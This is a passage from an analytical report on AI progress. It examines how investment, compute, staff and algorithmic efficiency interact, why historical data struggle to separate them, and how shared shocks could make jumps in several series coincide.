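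| AI company revenue | About 3× | 2026 estimate | Epoch AI data in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | November 2026 estimate | Epoch AI |
| Data purchases | No usable estimate | – | Cunningham and colleagues |

A shared budget could produce this pattern. Suppose a lab triples its spending in a year and divides the money as before. If computing power per dollar improves 1.49×, the rate Epoch AI reports for recent chips, the lab can buy 4.5 times as much compute. If average pay rises 20%, it can employ 2.5 times as many people. Compute would then grow faster than staff even though spending on both had tripled.

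The match is suggestive at best, because two series can each triple every year for unrelated reasons. We also can't tell from yearly growth rates whether the two series depart from their trends at the same time.

The averages also hide large differences between companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 2.4× a year at Anthropic, 2× at OpenAI and 1.4× at Google DeepMind. Revenue growth differs even more. In Epoch AI's comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew 10× a year and OpenAI's 3.4× after each reached annualized revenue of $1 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed to 7× a year after July 2025.

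The evidence that investment increases data is weaker than the evidence for compute and staff, because labs do not publish what they spend on data. They clearly pay for expert-written answers and for environments in which models practise tasks, and they very likely buy more when they have more money, but no one has measured this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest building partial estimates from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

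### Capital spending and the compute it buys

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and computers), according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). This is nearly three times the 2024 level, or growth of about 1.7× a year. The market research firm TrendForce also includes Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and puts the total for these nine cloud providers at $957 billion in 2026, up 106% on 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce expects a further 60% rise in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of 50%.

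Spending by the large American cloud companies was close to its projected level at the start of the year. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, compared with Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. The same trend projected $770 billion for the year, which implies roughly $200 billion in the third quarter. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that by the third quarter six companies were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year, or $250 billion a quarter. Klein's group includes SpaceX, which accounts for some of the difference, so it is unclear whether spending rose above the trend.

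Dollar totals like these tend to overstate how much research compute has grown, partly because component prices can rise. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, made up 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 and 63% by 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the cost of the other components stayed the same, the parts for one chip became about 30% more expensive. Some of that increase paid for better performance, since newer chips carry more memory, but a shortage also raises prices without adding compute.

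Anthropic's results show the effect of a shortage more directly. Its compute bill rose 78% between the second and third quarters, and $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term rentals. The company said these cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. If the premium was 50%, and Anthropic paid none in the second quarter, its compute use rose by only about 48%.

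Many of the chips are also used for work other than research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 40% of its 2025 compute budget on serving users. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs, so cloud companies' capital spending is an even less reliable guide to research.

These effects multiply. Take a lab that doubles its spending on compute, pays 25% more for each chip-hour, and cuts the share of compute used for research from 60% to 50%. Its research compute grows by a factor of

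2 × (1/1.25) × (50/60) ≈ 1.33

so a doubling in dollars becomes a rise of one third in the input that matters for new algorithms.

The error can also go the other way when a better chip arrives. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. Epoch AI's long-run trend for added computing capacity, 2.5× a year, implies a rise of only about 26% a quarter. The doubling looks like a jump above that trend, but shipments of a single product are always uneven when a new generation comes out.

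### From funding to working chips

New money takes days to years to become usable compute. Epoch AI estimates how long each step takes and how large an investment must be before that step is needed. The last column applies those estimates to funding that arrives in January 2027.

| Step | Size of investment | Lead time | When the compute arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | Early 2027 |
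| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2028 to early 2029 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 2029 to early 2030 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years | Early 2029 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 2031 to early 2032 |

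Construction times vary a lot between projects. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years.

A funding decision affects different data series at different times. The funding shows up at once. Staff numbers may rise in the same year, and so may the number of experiments, because compute can be rented within weeks. The largest training run might not grow until a new data centre opens a year or two later, and the world's supply of chips will grow later still. These series would be strongly linked over five years, but comparing single calendar years could miss much of the connection.

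The delay is shorter for one lab than for the industry. A lab can quickly get more compute by renting chips that somebody else was using, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but this adds nothing to the world total. Because the leading labs use a minority of all AI chips, they can keep growing this way for a while if they are willing to outbid other users. The compute of the largest training run can therefore jump in a year when the total stock of chips grows at its usual rate.

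Money can also go unspent for a long time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including its credit line. This would cover about two years of expenses at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. An investment series based on fundraising or signed contracts would have jumped well before the chips they were meant to pay for were running.

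Epoch AI expected lead times to slow compute growth. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year of delay, which would delay OpenAI's first trillion-dollar stock of compute from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending growth has not slowed so far. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2× between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and Epoch AI later found that the company had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The forecast could still hold, because the longest delays apply to projects larger than any lab has yet completed.

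### From better models back to spending

Investment makes models more capable, which leads to further investment because better models attract more paying customers and persuade investors that future models will earn more. Cunningham and colleagues observe that labs have funded most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, expenses were about 2.2 times revenue at Anthropic, 6 times at MiniMax and 12 times at Z.ai.

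That has changed quickly at Anthropic. Its revenue nearly covered its expenses in the third quarter of 2026, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year. Expectations still matter for the long-term commitments. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, a price based mostly on profits it has yet to make. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

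The quarterly figures also show the order of events, which is rarely visible. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, when its compute bill rose 64%. Revenue growth then slowed to 47%, while growth in the compute bill rose to 78%. This is consistent with a lab that was short of chips and rented more as demand surged. But extra compute also lets a lab serve more customers, so the compute spending may have caused some of the revenue growth. Three quarters of data from one company are not enough to tell how much each drove the other.

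Cheaper training can also lead to more spending. Suppose a new method halves the cost of a given amount of effective compute. A lab that already had all the capability it wanted would save half the money, but a lab that responded by buying three times as much effective compute would spend 50% more. In general, when the quantity bought is proportional to price^(−η), spending is proportional to price^(1−η), so an algorithmic breakthrough that lowers the price would also raise investment whenever η is above 1.

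Nobody has a good estimate of η for AI training. Labs have spent more on training even as algorithms improved, which is consistent with a value above 1, but rising revenue and cheap funding would have had the same effect. On the customer side, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, but its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Its models also improved, so lower prices explain only part of the extra use.

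Cunningham and colleagues bring these effects together in one condition. It gives the point at which AI progress would keep speeding up without help from outside the loop:

r × a + b × (t + d) + b × e × a > 1

All the letters are elasticities. Capability changes by a% with 1% more algorithmic efficiency, t% with 1% more training compute and d% with 1% more data. A lab's budget changes by b% with 1% more capability. Algorithmic efficiency eventually changes by r% with 1% more capability and by e% with 1% more research compute.

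The term r × a is the research loop, in which better AI helps find better algorithms. In b × (t + d), better AI brings in money for larger training runs and more data. In b × e × a, the money pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms. The model assumes that labs' purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to the budget. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the three loops add up to more than 1, even if none exceeds 1 alone. For example, values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would be enough together, though the research loop would not be enough by itself.

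This affects how to read the earlier finding that no such acceleration had begun by mid-2026. Research effort rises by an estimated 9% or so per index point, but acceleration requires 15%. With compute held fixed, the research loop therefore supplies about 0.6 of the required gain, and the money loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

They might be large enough. If better models explained all of the threefold yearly growth in revenue while the index rose 14 points a year, each point would raise revenue by about 8%. In the same paper, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. Together these put b × t at about 0.5 and the total for the two loops at 1.1. The 9% is probably too high because it rests on engineers' own generous estimates, and the 8% is probably too high because revenue also grew as customers found more uses for existing models. The total shows that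 the negative finding depends on keeping spending fixed, but not that the condition holds.

The money loops are also slower. Cunningham and colleagues give this as a reason for concentrating their calibration on the research loop.

A loop too weak to sustain an acceleration still amplifies a one-off gain. Suppose a new method raises capability by 1 unit, and each round of extra revenue and investment returns 0.2 of the gain before it. The total is

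1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

With a return of 0.5, the total would be 2, and with 0.8 it would be 5. At 1 or above, the total would grow without limit.

How much of the 1.25 gain arrives in the first year depends on how long a round takes. If a round takes three months, as it might when a lab rents chips, nearly all of the gain arrives within the year. If it takes two years because the lab has to build a data centre, only the original gain of 1 arrives in the first year.

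*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of feedback across the whole economy, using mathematics that Cunningham and colleagues build on. In its model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result shows that feedback loops that look modest separately can have a large combined effect,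 but the simulation assumes the automation and does not predict when it will happen.

### What limits a large shock

The same elasticity can greatly overstate the effect of a large change. A single lab that receives 10% more money can buy about 10% more chips at the going price. But if every lab's funding doubles in the same year, the labs compete for chips that factories have already planned, and much of the money goes into higher prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. In the simple loop above, if shortages halved what each round of new money could buy, the return would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the total gain from 1.25 to 1.11.

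Power and local opposition also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That is small beside the $720 billion that four companies alone expect to spend in 2026. Cancellations matter more when companies try to expand suddenly, because a developer that loses a site may need years to prepare another.

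Investors also limit expansion by releasing money in stages. Epoch AI argues that they would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Its example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 met with disbelief. In Epoch AI's GATE model, by contrast, the best level of immediate investment is $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Staged funding splits what might have been one huge jump into smaller ones, separated by the time it takes to build and test each stage.

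It is less clear how soon money will become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that five large cloud companies were on course to have capital spending exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, which would make their plans more sensitive to investor sentiment. But in a later case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Epoch AI also expects revenue growth at the leading labs to slow from about 3× a year to 2× and then 1.5× as the companies grow, which would gradually weaken the loop.

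Long contracts also slow any fall in compute. A lab that has signed for years of capacity must keep paying after its funding drops, and a half-built data centre will often be worth finishing. A collapse in investor confidence would therefore reduce share prices and new contracts first. Short-term rentals and hiring could fall within months, but the stock of chips would probably keep growing for a year or more as existing orders are delivered.

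## Why historical data struggle to separate the drivers

Spending, training compute and algorithmic efficiency rose together at fairly steady rates for most of the past decade, so it is hard to tell from past data how strongly each affects the others. Labs also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, and researchers infer efficiency from the progress that compute does not explain. These problems make it easy to infer a false connection or miss a real one.

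### Trends that rise together

A common way to divide past progress between compute and algorithms is to fit an equation such as

C = k × ln F + b × t

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and t is its release date in years. The slope k is the capability gained per unit of log compute. The coefficient b is the yearly gain at a fixed amount of compute, which the equation attributes to better methods. Matching that gain with compute alone would take exp(b/k) times as much compute, so exp(b/k) is the yearly growth in efficiency.

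Now suppose that compute grows at a steady logarithmic rate, g. Leaving out constants, ln F equals g × t, and the equation becomes

C = (k × g + b) × t

The data now determine only the sum k × g + b. A higher k fits just as well if b is lower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly gain of leading models at 0.55 units on its capability scale. If compute grew 5× a year, g is 1.61, and the same history is consistent with very different rates of algorithmic progress:

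| Slope, k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain left for algorithms | Implied growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20× |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5.3× |
| 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4× |

These slopes all come from the Rosetta Stone study, which built its scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For its main estimate, the study measured the slope k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because better methods cannot explain differences between models that share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and the yearly gain at fixed compute, b, was 0.297, so exp(b/k) gives the study's central estimate of 6× a year.

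Each family contributed only four models, and the slopes differ a good deal. LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 implies 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies 20×. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The team also fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, which gave a slope of 0.22 and efficiency growth of 2.7× a year. This slope is probably too high because later models had better methods as well as more compute, and the slope includes gains from both. When the team added release dates to the regression, the estimate of efficiency growth rose to about 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. The central estimate is about 3×, 6× or 20× a year, depending on how the effects of compute and time are separated.

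Real compute figures scatter around their trend, which gives a regression a little information for separating the effect of compute from that of time. If r is the correlation between log compute and time, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. A correlation of 0.95 makes the standard errors about three times larger, and 0.99 makes them about seven times larger. Adding spending as a third variable makes the problem worse, because spending rises with the other two.

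Even a precise coefficient on time would not show that time caused the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the Transformer's gain depends on scale. While compute grows at a constant rate, such a gain looks the same in the data as one that arrives every year regardless of scale. The data can distinguish the two explanations only when compute departs from its trend.

The historical record also lacks the most informative combinations of compute and methods. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that it cannot show how a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have performed with the methods of GPT-4's time. Labs have no commercial reason to train very large models with obsolete methods, so the data rarely include such models.

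### If the slope itself has changed

The Rosetta Stone estimates assume that k is constant over time. On a graph of capability against log compute, better methods then move the whole line upwards without making it steeper, so the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. The team calls this assumption scale-independence and acknowledges that it may be wrong.

To see what would change, write k₀ and b₀ for the older line and k₁ and b₁ for the newer one. Setting their capabilities equal gives the compute-equivalent gain, G, for a new model trained with compute F:

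ln G = (k₁/k₀ − 1) × ln F + (b₁ − b₀)/k₀

If the slopes are equal, the first term disappears. If the newer slope is 5% higher, the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP is about 1.6 times the gain at 10²¹ FLOP, and if it is 10% higher, the gain is 2.5 times as large. Differences this small would be undetectable among family slopes that range from 0.12 to 0.20.

The team notes that compute requirements might therefore fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹ FLOP. The capability gained at a fixed compute budget would also depend on the size of the budget, which matters for a software-only acceleration.

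As a check, the team looked for models that reached similar capability with less compute. The implied efficiency growth ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The team also compared models that used similar amounts of compute at different dates, and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units. The gain was 1.6 near 10²³ FLOP, 0.3 near 10²⁴ and 1.2 above 10²⁶·⁵, where the trend rests on three models. This pattern does not establish a reliable effect of scale, and the team did not try to infer one.

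### Labs choose their compute

A different problem arises because labs do not receive their compute at random. Ho and colleagues' 2024 model treats all labs as having equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, drops that assumption. To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill looks only at training data, as if models had unlimited parameters and their loss had no floor:

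ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β × r × t − β × ε

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, B is a constant and β is the scaling exponent for data. The rate r is how fast better methods reduce the data needed. The new term, ε, is how much better or worse a lab's methods are than the average for that year.

Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. This can bias the estimates if ε is related to D, and it probably is, because labs test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run.

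Whitfill shows which way the error goes. If labs with better methods also use more data, the regression gives data some of the credit that belongs to methods and underestimates algorithmic progress. If labs with better methods use less data, it overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill's result can be rearranged as

r̂ + g = (r + g) × v / (v + c)

where r̂ is the estimated rate, g is now the yearly growth of log data, c is the covariance between log data and ε, and v is the variance of log data around its trend. The formula holds when c is greater than −v, so the relationship must not be too strongly negative. It also shows how selection makes the problem of shared trends worse. When all labs follow nearly the same trend, v is small, and even a slight relationship between methods and data can badly distort the estimate.

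Whitfill then simulated the error 1,000 times for each correlation, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho's data. Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year, measured in logarithms, or 1.57×, in every simulation. With a correlation of +0.5 between log data and the quality of methods, the regression estimated 16.5% a year, or 1.18×. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%, or 2.5×. Under the formula, these results imply that data grew about 2.6× a year and that c was about a quarter the size of v. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how widely methods are assumed to differ between labs.

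It is hard to say whether the correlation is positive or negative. Well-funded labs can buy data and hire good researchers, which suggests a positive correlation. But a lab with much better methods may be able to lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one, which suggests a negative correlation. The shared budgets of AI companies make a positive correlation somewhat more likely across the industry, though it may be negative among the few labs at the frontier.

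The best available clue suggests that the second explanation is right and that progress has been overestimated. Experiments that keep methods fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' observational estimate is about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so using 0.37 would cut the logarithmic rate to about a ninth, reducing progress from 3× a year to 1.13×. Ho has called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate.

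The ninefold figure is probably too high. Whitfill offers it only as a preliminary estimate and says the exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. Hoffmann's older central value of 0.28 would give a factor of seven.

Whitfill's simplified model also implies that selection cannot explain the whole difference. Despite the bias, the regression correctly estimates β × (r + g), the total yearly fall in log loss. Ho's exponent of 0.04, with algorithmic progress of roughly 0.9 a year and data growth of 0.95, gives a total of about 0.07. If β were really 0.37, data growth alone would have reduced log loss by 0.35 a year, nearly five times as much, and methods would have had to get worse every year to offset most of that reduction. Some of the difference must therefore have another cause, such as the missing floor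 in the simplified model.

### Errors in compute become errors in efficiency

Researchers calculate algorithmic efficiency as a residual. They estimate effective compute from a model's capability and then subtract training compute on a logarithmic scale. If they overestimate training compute by 30%, they underestimate efficiency by the same factor. Such errors create a negative correlation between the two series.

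Let u be the true shock to log compute in some year, meaning its departure from trend, and let a be the true shock to log efficiency. If e is the error in recorded log compute, researchers will record a compute shock of u + e and an efficiency shock of a − e. Suppose that u, a and e are independent and that each has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a typical departure of about 35%. Then

covariance = −0.3² = −0.09

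variance of each recorded series = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18

correlation = −0.09 / 0.18 = −0.5

So two drivers with no connection at all would appear to have a fairly strong negative one. A real positive connection can also disappear, as the last column shows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Measured correlation if the true one is 0 | Measured correlation if the true one is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
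| 0.15 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.80 | −0.70 |

With an error of 0.3, even perfectly correlated shocks would give a measured correlation of zero. These figures assume that researchers measure capability exactly. A further, independent error of 0.3 in effective compute would weaken the −0.5 correlation to about −0.4.

If estimates of training compute are off by the same factor every year, the error cancels out of the growth rates. The growth rates will be wrong if that factor changes, which is likely when labs adopt a new kind of training and public estimates take time to catch up.

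Comparing individual models can leave a very large residual. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement each month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives this example as a warning about its own direct method. More plausibly, xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did, or one of the compute estimates is wrong.

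Leaving out a teacher model's compute can cause an even larger error. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times.

### Chinese labs with fewer chips

Cases where one driver departed from its trend while the others did not should be more informative. American export controls on advanced chips look promising because they reduce Chinese labs' compute for political reasons, regardless of how good the labs' methods are. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. If algorithmic efficiency at Chinese labs kept growing at its usual rate under the controls, that would suggest it does not depend much on compute.

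Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September that Chinese AI labs, faced with less compute and fewer tokens, were narrowing the gap with American labs by being more efficient. Brookings, an American research institution, puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind.

However, these labs also lack capital, which Brookings blames for their shortage of compute, along with export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025. A lab with less money would have fewer chips even without export controls, and probably less to spend on staff and data too.

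Chinese labs also benefit from compute that other labs paid for. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and other channels. American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts told *Fortune* (Osmonbekov) that this was not the only explanation. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops* that China's open approach, in which most labs publish their models, helps them innovate close to the frontier despite having less compute.

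Smuggled chips also make the residual unreliable. Suppose a Chinese lab matches an American model six months later with what looks like a fifth of the compute, which would mean efficiency grew 25× a year. If the lab really used twice as much compute as outsiders believe, efficiency grew only about 6× a year.

The outlook had changed by late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and named export controls, still-maturing domestic chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation as causes. A crackdown alone would have helped show how much Chinese labs relied on American models, but with several pressures acting at once, nobody can attribute a wider gap to any one of them.

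The Chinese case shows that a lab can stay within about a year of the frontier without the largest supply of chips, but not how far that lab would fall behind if no other lab had such a large supply either.

### Capability gains without larger training runs

Capability has sometimes kept rising while training compute grew little. In February 2026, Ho observed that this had happened over the previous year. If efficiency gains came only from applying old methods at larger scale, progress should have slowed. Ho thinks better data explain these gains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do, though better data could themselves make the capability trend steeper.

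Progress seems to have sped up. The Rosetta Stone team's method for detecting accelerations found a change in April 2024, when the pace of leading models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the team's threshold of 2. The finding is also uncertain because the method reported accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

The gains after 2024 are good evidence that capability can rise without larger training runs, but much weaker evidence that efficiency does not depend on compute. Experiments account for more of a lab's compute than final runs do, and a lab can expand its experiments while its largest run stays the same size. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer questions, which raises their benchmark scores but is not counted in training totals.

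Unrecorded post-training compute also makes the drivers hard to separate. With the average slope of 0.168, a pace of 0.69 units a year would require efficiency to grow 60× a year if training compute stayed flat. If total training compute grew 5× a year, but outsiders did not see the part used for reinforcement learning, efficiency would need to grow only 12× a year. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to rule out either case.

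Comparing models trained with the same compute in different years avoids some of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scored much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this implies efficiency growth of 2× to 5× a year. A larger training run cannot explain the difference, but the later model drew on five years of experiments by a much larger industry, and the comparison does not show how much progress there would have been without them.

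### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

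This case is in some ways better than the export controls for separating the drivers. Anthropic changed the timing of one kind of compute while its research continued, and a decision to improve security has little to do with how efficiently the company can train models. But Anthropic also acted out of concern about alignment, which means it judged some of its methods inadequate, so the decision was not entirely independent of their quality.

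In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If each day of delayed pretraining set progress back by a day, the effect would be at least 42 days, so the estimate is about 5% to 7% of that.

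Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In the group's model, repeatedly going two weeks without the newest model for research delays progress more than starting one pretraining run six weeks late.

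These numbers all follow from assumptions about how much compute and AI labour contribute to research, including the judgements behind the group's modelled compute cuts. They are not measurements, so using them as evidence that pretraining compute matters little would be circular.

The delay itself will also provide little evidence, at least to outsiders. If efficiency normally improves 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, it improves about 1.3-fold in six weeks. Halving that pace would cut the gain to 1.14-fold. This shortfall of about 12% is much smaller than the 35% error in compute from the earlier example and would be hard to detect in the performance of a single model.

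Anthropic's chips may also have stayed in use during the pretraining pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might be using them for post-training, as part of its normal cycle. If some went to experiments, experiment compute rose while pretraining stopped, and efficiency could improve faster than usual. A comparison with OpenAI would not settle this, because Fortune (2026) had reported temporary slowdowns at both companies in September.

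Anthropic itself could learn more, because it knows how it reassigned its chips and staff and could test its methods at a fixed training budget before, during and after the delay. Its new waiting period and a pause in model launches would still make the effect of late pretraining hard to isolate.

### Experiments that would separate the drivers

Researchers can break the link between time and compute by training models with combinations missing from the historical record, such as old methods with a lot of compute and new methods with very little. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small LSTMs and Transformers. Ho would like to see similar experiments at larger scales, and ones that include better data and post-training.

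Training five methods from different years at each of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would take about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly 0.01% of the compute in the largest pretraining runs, although tuning each method properly could multiply that figure several times. The results would give a separate slope for each method and test whether the capability lines are parallel. They would measure how much a method helps once it exists, but not how much compute it takes to find one.

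To measure how experiment compute affects algorithmic progress, a lab could randomly assign different amounts of compute to its research teams for several months. It would then train a model with each team's best method, using the same budget each time. Random assignment removes the selection problem that Whitfill describes, because a team's compute no longer depends on how promising its methods look. The teams would have to keep their discoveries from each other until the end, which few labs would want.

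AI agents make this kind of experiment more practical. A lab can start many identical groups of agents from the same code and vary their compute, the number of agents, or both. Varying both would also show how well research labour can replace experiment compute. The main weakness is that a trial of a few months favours quick improvements over ideas that take years to work.

Researchers outside the labs could follow Whitfill's other suggestion and look for instruments, such as late chip deliveries, power failures and construction delays. These events change a lab's compute for reasons that usually have nothing to do with its algorithms. One event is weak evidence, but with a record of several dozen, including dates and the amount of compute lost, researchers might be able to tell whether efficiency falls below trend afterwards.

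The residual error has a cheaper remedy, which is to estimate each model's compute in two independent ways. One estimate could use the number of chips and the length of the run, and the other the number of parameters and training tokens. Researchers would use the first estimate, with error e₁, as the compute series and subtract the second, with error e₂, to calculate efficiency. If the two errors are independent of each other and of the true shocks, then

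Cov(u + e₁, a − e₂) = Cov(u, a)

and the false negative covariance disappears. Both estimates would still miss the compute of a teacher model, so labs would have to disclose that separately.

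## How dependence changes the probability of joint jumps

No experiment has yet shown how strongly compute, algorithms and investment affect one another. A forecaster can still work out how much this matters by assuming different strengths of dependence and calculating how often several series would jump in the same year. All the jump probabilities, standard deviations and correlations in these calculations are illustrative, not estimates from data on AI.

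### Shared trends and shared shocks

Two series can be strongly correlated because both trend upward, even if their jumps are independent. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, each with independent random deviations from its trend. Let the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, so that a typical one is a factor of two. (The earlier examples of errors in compute used 0.3 in natural logarithms, which is only about 35%.) Over ten yearly observations, the correlation between the two series would be about 0.97. Their deviations would be uncorrelated, so a jump in compute would not help a forecaster predict a jump in efficiency.

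Jumps are measured against a baseline that includes the trend, so a shared trend does not make them coincide. Only a shared shock makes jumps coincide, by pushing two or more series away from their trends at once.

The most obvious possible cause of a joint jump is a surge in investment. Whitfill and colleagues think a compute slowdown would plausibly come with a hiring slowdown, because the same investment process drives both. The same argument should apply to a surge. In a version of their model that includes staff, research effort depends on compute to the power of 0.33 and on labour to the power of 0.67, using estimates for OpenAI. If experiment compute doubles relative to its trend while staff numbers do not change, algorithmic efficiency eventually reaches about 1.24 times its trend. If staff numbers double too, it reaches 1.93 times. On a logarithmic scale, a funding shock that increases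 both inputs by the same proportion has three times the effect of one that increases only compute.

### One event that hits several series

Insurers have a standard way to calculate how often losses coincide. *Common Poisson Shock Models* (Lindskog and McNeil, 2003) assumes that independent shocks arrive at random and that a single shock can cause several kinds of loss. For example, one windstorm might damage buildings only in France, while a larger one also damages buildings in Germany.

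The same model can describe jumps in AI. Take three series, such as spending, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that each jumps with a probability of 5% a year. If they are independent, then

P(all three jump) = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

P(at least one jumps) = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

Now suppose that a common shock with a probability of 2% a year makes all three jump. Each series should still jump in 5% of years overall, so its own separate causes must have a lower probability, q:

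1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − q) = 0.05

This gives q = 3.06%, and the two probabilities become

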